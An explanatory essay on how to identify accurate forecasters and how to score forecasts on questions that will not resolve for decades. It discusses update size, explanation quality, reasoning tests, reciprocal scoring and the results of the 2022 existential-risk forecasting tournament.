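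Making people's updates 20 to 30% larger improved the score of their last forecasts by about 0.3%, while shrinking the updates worsened it by up to 4%. Even people who made small updates would have done slightly better with larger ones. But choosing people by update size mattered far more than adjusting their updates. The last forecasts of people who made small updates scored 0.22, compared with 0.29 for people who made large ones (lower is better).

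Another test in the same paper seems to show the opposite. If someone updates correctly, the squared changes in her forecast, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should on average add up to p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast. For a first forecast of 25%, the expected total is 0.188. In the Assad example, the total is close to that if he stays in office, at 0.04 + 0.13 + 0.01, or about 0.18. Across all questions, people who made large updates moved too much, while those who made small ones moved by nearly the right amount. Both findings can be true if people reacted to noise along the way but still ended too far from the answer.

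A randomised experiment adds some evidence about cause and effect. The project assigned about half of its forecasters to an hour of training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, combine several sources and revise their forecasts when news arrived. The training did not tell them to make small updates. Trained forecasters were about 8 to 10% more accurate each season, and their updates were 12% smaller. They also updated 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

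Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy. That estimate is less trustworthy than the estimate of the training's overall effect, because the experiment randomised training and not the size of people's updates. Training may have improved first forecasts, which then needed less correction. The simulation fits that explanation better than the idea that small updates help in themselves.

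### Written explanations

Forecasters often explain their reasoning, and an organiser can read their explanations before the outcomes are known. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. They combined the results into one score per explanation.

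The score's correlation with accuracy is only 0.19 for a single forecast but rises to 0.51 when a person's results are averaged over at least ten questions. The score is mainly useful for finding weak forecasters. Among single forecasts, accuracy rose sharply across the worst third of explanations and then barely changed.

Other forecasters' ratings of an explanation's usefulness predicted its writer's accuracy less well than the model's score did, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.50 respectively on the same sample. The raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of a single forecast.

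Karvetski and colleagues also compared several signs of skill across seasons. Past accuracy had an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy the next season, followed by small updates (0.57), explanations (0.55) and the number of forecasts per question (0.52). These figures are not comparable with the season-to-season correlations of 0.37 and 0.44, because the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered. People who answer many questions one year tend to do so the next, which can make this measure look more stable than accuracy alone. The order is still informative, and Atanasov and Himmelstein also put past accuracy first.

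### Choosing people with no forecasts at all

Before anyone has made a forecast, reasoning tests are the best guide to who will be accurate. In the Good Judgment Project data, the reasoning score combined tests of numeracy, pattern recognition and resistance to tempting wrong answers. Two of the tests are free, and those two alone predicted accuracy as well as the full set.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence also predicted accuracy in a later tournament. Scores on individual tests had correlations with accuracy of 0.15 to 0.20 among volunteers and about 0.3 among paid online workers, possibly because the volunteers were more alike. If a tournament admits only people with very high test scores, the tests can't do much to distinguish between them.

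Asking people to describe how they think is much less useful. In earlier research, Tetlock distinguished "foxes", who draw on many ideas, from "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. Among the experts he studied, the foxes were better calibrated. But in the Good Judgment Project, a questionnaire on the same distinction did not significantly predict accuracy, and the project did not use it to choose superforecasters.

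Credentials and self-rated expertise were no better at identifying accurate forecasters. In a study of clinical trial predictions, doctors who had worked on a trial were slightly less accurate about its results than outside observers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The Good Judgment Project's results show that an organiser choosing among educated volunteers shouldn't give extra weight to a doctorate. They don't show that education is irrelevant, because the project recruited only graduates and people about to graduate.

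A newer test combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues report in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, first posted in 2024, that it takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy. The top 20% of those who took it forecast about as well as known superforecasters. A former Good Judgment Project participant, in a newsletter article also called *the forecasting proficiency test*, gave lower figures of just over 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone, probably from an earlier version. The forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve, so an organiser who needs an answer the same day can use only the reasoning tasks. Like proxy scores and written explanations, the test is better at identifying poor forecasters than the very best.

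### Using several signs at once

Many of these measures overlap. For example, someone whose first forecast is close to the crowd's usually has less reason to make a large update. To find out what each measure adds, Atanasov and Himmelstein used a regression method that drops measures that contribute too little.

When no outcomes were available, the strongest predictor of a forecaster's accuracy was how close their first forecasts were to the crowd's. The second strongest was how confident those first forecasts were, although confidence on its own correlated only weakly with accuracy. The best forecasters tended to agree with the crowd about which way a question would go but were more confident. This may be partly because the crowd forecast was too cautious. If so, extremizing it more would make individual confidence less informative. Frequent updating also helped predict accuracy, while reasoning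 tests added very little.

Once half the outcomes were known, past accuracy became important and the model no longer needed reasoning tests, but closeness to the crowd and confidence on the new questions still improved the prediction.

Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that a company forecasting its own sales or launch dates set the first weights using proxy scores and how its forecasters update their predictions, then rely mostly on accuracy as questions resolve over the following weeks or months. Employment rules may prevent the company from using intelligence tests, and the experience listed in staff records is unlikely to help much.

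## Forecasting questions that will not resolve for decades

The methods described so far need questions that eventually resolve. An organiser who asks whether an engineered pandemic will wipe out humanity by 2100 can't score the forecasts for decades, and no one could score them if humanity did die out.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a new kind of tournament for such questions. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and his two coauthors argued that ordinary tournaments reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon, which may have little bearing on whether humanity survives. Some of the most useful questions never resolve at all, such as what would have happened if a government had not adopted a policy.

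### What such a tournament has to do

Several of the ten challenges the paper lists concern which questions to ask. Organisers cannot yet score a forecast about 2070, but they can score forecasts about events in the next few years that would make a later catastrophe more or less likely. To find those events, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose that teams draw conditional trees. Each tree branches on whether a short-run event happens, and forecasters estimate the long-run risk on each branch. A question is good if the two estimates are far apart and forecasters agree closely on each one.

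Suppose forecasters put the risk of nuclear war at 20% on average if a treaty collapses and 8% if it survives, and the standard deviation of their forecasts is 4 points in each case. The paper's "evidence ratio" divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, giving 12/4, or 3. If the question were whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, instead of whether the treaty will collapse, the ratio would be close to zero. But the ratio measures what forecasters think matters, and they could all be wrong about that. It also ignores how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would change everyone's estimates, but it is so unlikely that an organiser would probably learn nothing by asking about it.

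One tree in the paper runs from AI's programming ability through economic growth to a catastrophe caused by AI. Its percentages appear to be illustrations rather than Atanasov's own forecasts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later tested the method on the debate about AI risk in *Conditional Trees* (2024), which Atanasov did not co-author.

Very small probabilities pose a separate problem, because people tend to give a remote danger too much weight when a question draws their attention to it and to ignore it otherwise. The Brier score barely penalizes these errors. Someone who says 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is 1 in 100 worsens her expected score by only 0.0002. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore prefer a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, where higher is better. If the event occurs, a forecast of 1 in 100 scores −4.6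 and a forecast of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 1.96 and 2.00. The drawback of the logarithmic score is that anyone who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens, which no later score can offset.

The three oppose scores that punish underestimating these risks more than overestimating them, which some people favor because the stakes are so lopsided. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to add any extra caution afterwards, since the tournament would eventually lose its credibility if forecasts were inflated.

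Policymakers also want the reasons behind forecasts, so the paper proposes rewarding explanations that improve other people's forecasts and penalizing those that make them worse. If a reader moves from 30% to 50% after reading an explanation and the event happens, her squared error on "yes" falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the writer earns 0.24 points. If the event doesn't happen, her error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the writer loses 0.16 points.

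Atanasov and his coauthors guessed that recruiting people mainly for skill would give the most accurate forecasts, while recruiting for a variety of viewpoints might produce better questions and explanations. They wrote that no one knows which mix of humans and AI will forecast these risks best.

Finally, publishing a good answer can be dangerous. The authors say it would be reckless to hold a contest to identify the pathogens that someone could most efficiently edit to cause harm. They would slow down wherever leading scientists raise an alarm, as scientists were then doing about engineered pandemics, and otherwise keep the research open.

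### Scoring forecasters against each other

Much of the proposal rests on reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues had introduced the year before in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Atanasov is not a co-author, but they thank him for discussions. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them at random into two teams and keeps the teams apart. Each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median forecast, whereas proxy scoring compares people with a crowd they weren't trying to match. The organiser can score everyone as soon as both teams have answered.

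Suppose the question is whether a pandemic will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The five members of Team B answer 1%, 3%, 4%, 7% and 30%, so their median is 4%. A member of Team A who said 6% is two points from that median, and her squared error is 0.02², or 0.0004. A teammate who said 14% is ten points away and has a squared error of 0.01, 25 times as large. Using the median, rather than the mean of 9%, keeps the one forecast of 30% from dominating.

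Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal question, a practice they call shadowing. For example, a forecaster gives her own probability of a pandemic, then predicts another team's median forecast. She learns her score on the second question within days. If the organiser also adds reciprocal questions to ones that resolve in a year or two, the outcomes will show whether people who predict other forecasters well also predict events well, and how quickly that link weakens as the time to resolution grows.

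The authors expected accuracy to decline as forecasts looked further ahead, whatever the scoring rule. They expected a slower decline under reciprocal scoring, because people take more care when they expect a score this week than when they expect one in 20 years. They had no long-run data to support this.

### Why forecasters might answer honestly

Rewarding people for agreeing with each other doesn't obviously reward the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all build serious models and arrive at 500 million. The prize is the same in each case, and each is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can change their answer alone without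 losing the prize.

The authors rule out lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the research and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. They also assume that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna only by doing the research themselves, which they will do if the prize is worth the effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the result as a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other.

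But forecasters trying to match another team's answer can also converge on a well-known published estimate instead of the truth. Such an estimate is much easier to find than the result of a serious model, and everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. The 2022 proposal would encourage participants to compare their forecasts with the risk estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. This is a sensible check on insular thinking, but it also gives a lazy forecaster a good guess at what the other team will say.

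The paper also presents a more general model, in which each forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say. If everyone's information is right on average, and she has no reason to think the others see things differently, she expects them to say what she believes, so she reports her belief. But if she believes the risk is 10%, expects the other team to say 4%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, her best answer is a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 4%, or 5.5%. A bigger prize encourages more effort, but it also moves dissenters' answers closer to what they expect the others to say.

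The safeguards are mostly practical:

- **Expected bias.** A forecaster who thinks the other team consists of alarmists will imitate alarmists. The organiser should use people known for accuracy, whose views on the question are hard to guess.
- **Private information.** Someone who has read an obscure article may ignore it because the other team hasn't seen it. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The finder still has to persuade her teammates, or their median won't move.
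- **Low effort.** Everyone has to contribute visibly to team discussions, and judges rate the explanations.
- **Collusion.** The organiser hides who is on which team, monitors the discussions and can score people against several teams or against randomly chosen individuals.

In a trial of the method with experienced forecasters, 12 of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports sometimes differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average. The theory's prediction that everyone would report honestly therefore did not hold, even in a group chosen for its record.

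### Does it work?

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions that would resolve at the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters most closely, and the third was told that winners would be drawn at random.

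The researchers scaled error so that the group with no incentive to be accurate had a mean of zero, and lower numbers were better. The median error was −0.53 for people scored on accuracy, −0.52 for people scored reciprocally and −0.34 for the group with no incentive. When the researchers scored the whole range of values that people thought possible, instead of only their middle estimate, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy scoring (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

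So trying to match good forecasters can motivate people about as well as trying to be right. However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing on accuracy, which tied the participants' target to real outcomes. When two teams predict each other's views of 2100, neither team's target is tied to real outcomes in this way.

The trial with experienced forecasters was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen people forecast US deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the total. The researchers told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately. Otherwise, a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

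The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Such agreement and speed would be valuable to a government during a pandemic. But the pooled median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, and deaths had exceeded that by more than 200,000 before the end of September.

These misses don't show that the policy rankings were wrong, because forecasters can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know which measures would reduce it most. Later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. They gave less support to the teams' top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, although the version the teams considered was stricter than most real orders.

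The trial shows why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Both teams read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and came from the same small group of successful forecasters. If a model they all trusted was too optimistic, each team would have correctly predicted the other's overly optimistic forecasts and scored well. The mathematical argument doesn't rule this out, because it depends on the assumption that everyone's information is right on average.

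Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions". They call reciprocal scores "imperfect proxies" that deserve trust only where they have proved useful. To judge usefulness, they would look for less random variation in forecasts, less bias, or better predictions of events that do resolve. Only the last can reliably expose an error that everyone shares, because a crowd can agree consistently on a wrong answer. That evidence takes years to collect, and success on two-year questions wouldn't establish that the method works on 50-year questions.

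A forecast is useful if it is accurate and leaves time to act, but accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. In one illustration by Atanasov and his coauthors, a forecast nine years ahead retains 42% of its short-run accuracy and one 49 years ahead retains 13%. Forecasts would then be most useful 5 to 10 years ahead. If accuracy fades more slowly, as they hope it would under reciprocal scoring, the most useful range is 20 to 40 years. These accuracy curves are guesses, but Atanasov and his coauthors conclude from them that humanity's survival may be best treated as a series of problems 5 to 10 years long, with policymakers adjusting as each new set of forecasts comes in.

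### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which took up several of these ideas. Karger, Tetlock and others wrote up the results. Atanasov's part was to co-write the earlier proposal, and he is not listed as an author of the results.

The tournament had 169 participants. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up its findings on biological risks with the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The institute recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risks, so they were probably more worried about those risks than experts in general.

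Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams and wrote the best arguments for their team's median and for higher and lower numbers. Later they saw other forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the process to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made others more accurate, much as the proposal had suggested. It also kept questions about pathogens causing extinction out of the main tournament, because written arguments about them might have helped someone cause harm. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys without giving reasons.

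The two groups disagreed most about AI. In the published results, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The seven biological-risk experts who completed the final survey put the chance of extinction from pathogens at 1.01%, compared with 0.012% for superforecasters. Yet Williams and the institute found that the groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Either some people's overall estimates were inconsistent with their specific ones, or the experts had other routes in mind.

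Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's position. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome was too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

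Reciprocal scoring depends on careful people expecting each other to reach the same answer, so lasting disagreement between groups is a serious problem for it. The COVID-19 teams did expect this of each other, but they were the same kind of people reading the same material. When two groups start far apart and stay there, a forecaster's best answer depends on which group's median she has to predict, so the organiser's choice of panel largely decides the result.

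### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

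| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI results are better evidence that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress than that they misjudged its dangers, including extinction. The experts also expected faster technological change in other fields, where this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Still, someone who thought the danger was small partly because they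 expected slow progress should now reconsider.

Combining forecasts helped, as it had in earlier tournaments. Median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but they did not clearly beat a simple projection of existing trends.

The institute also checked whether people who did well on the resolved questions held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy could not be used to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust. Many more questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
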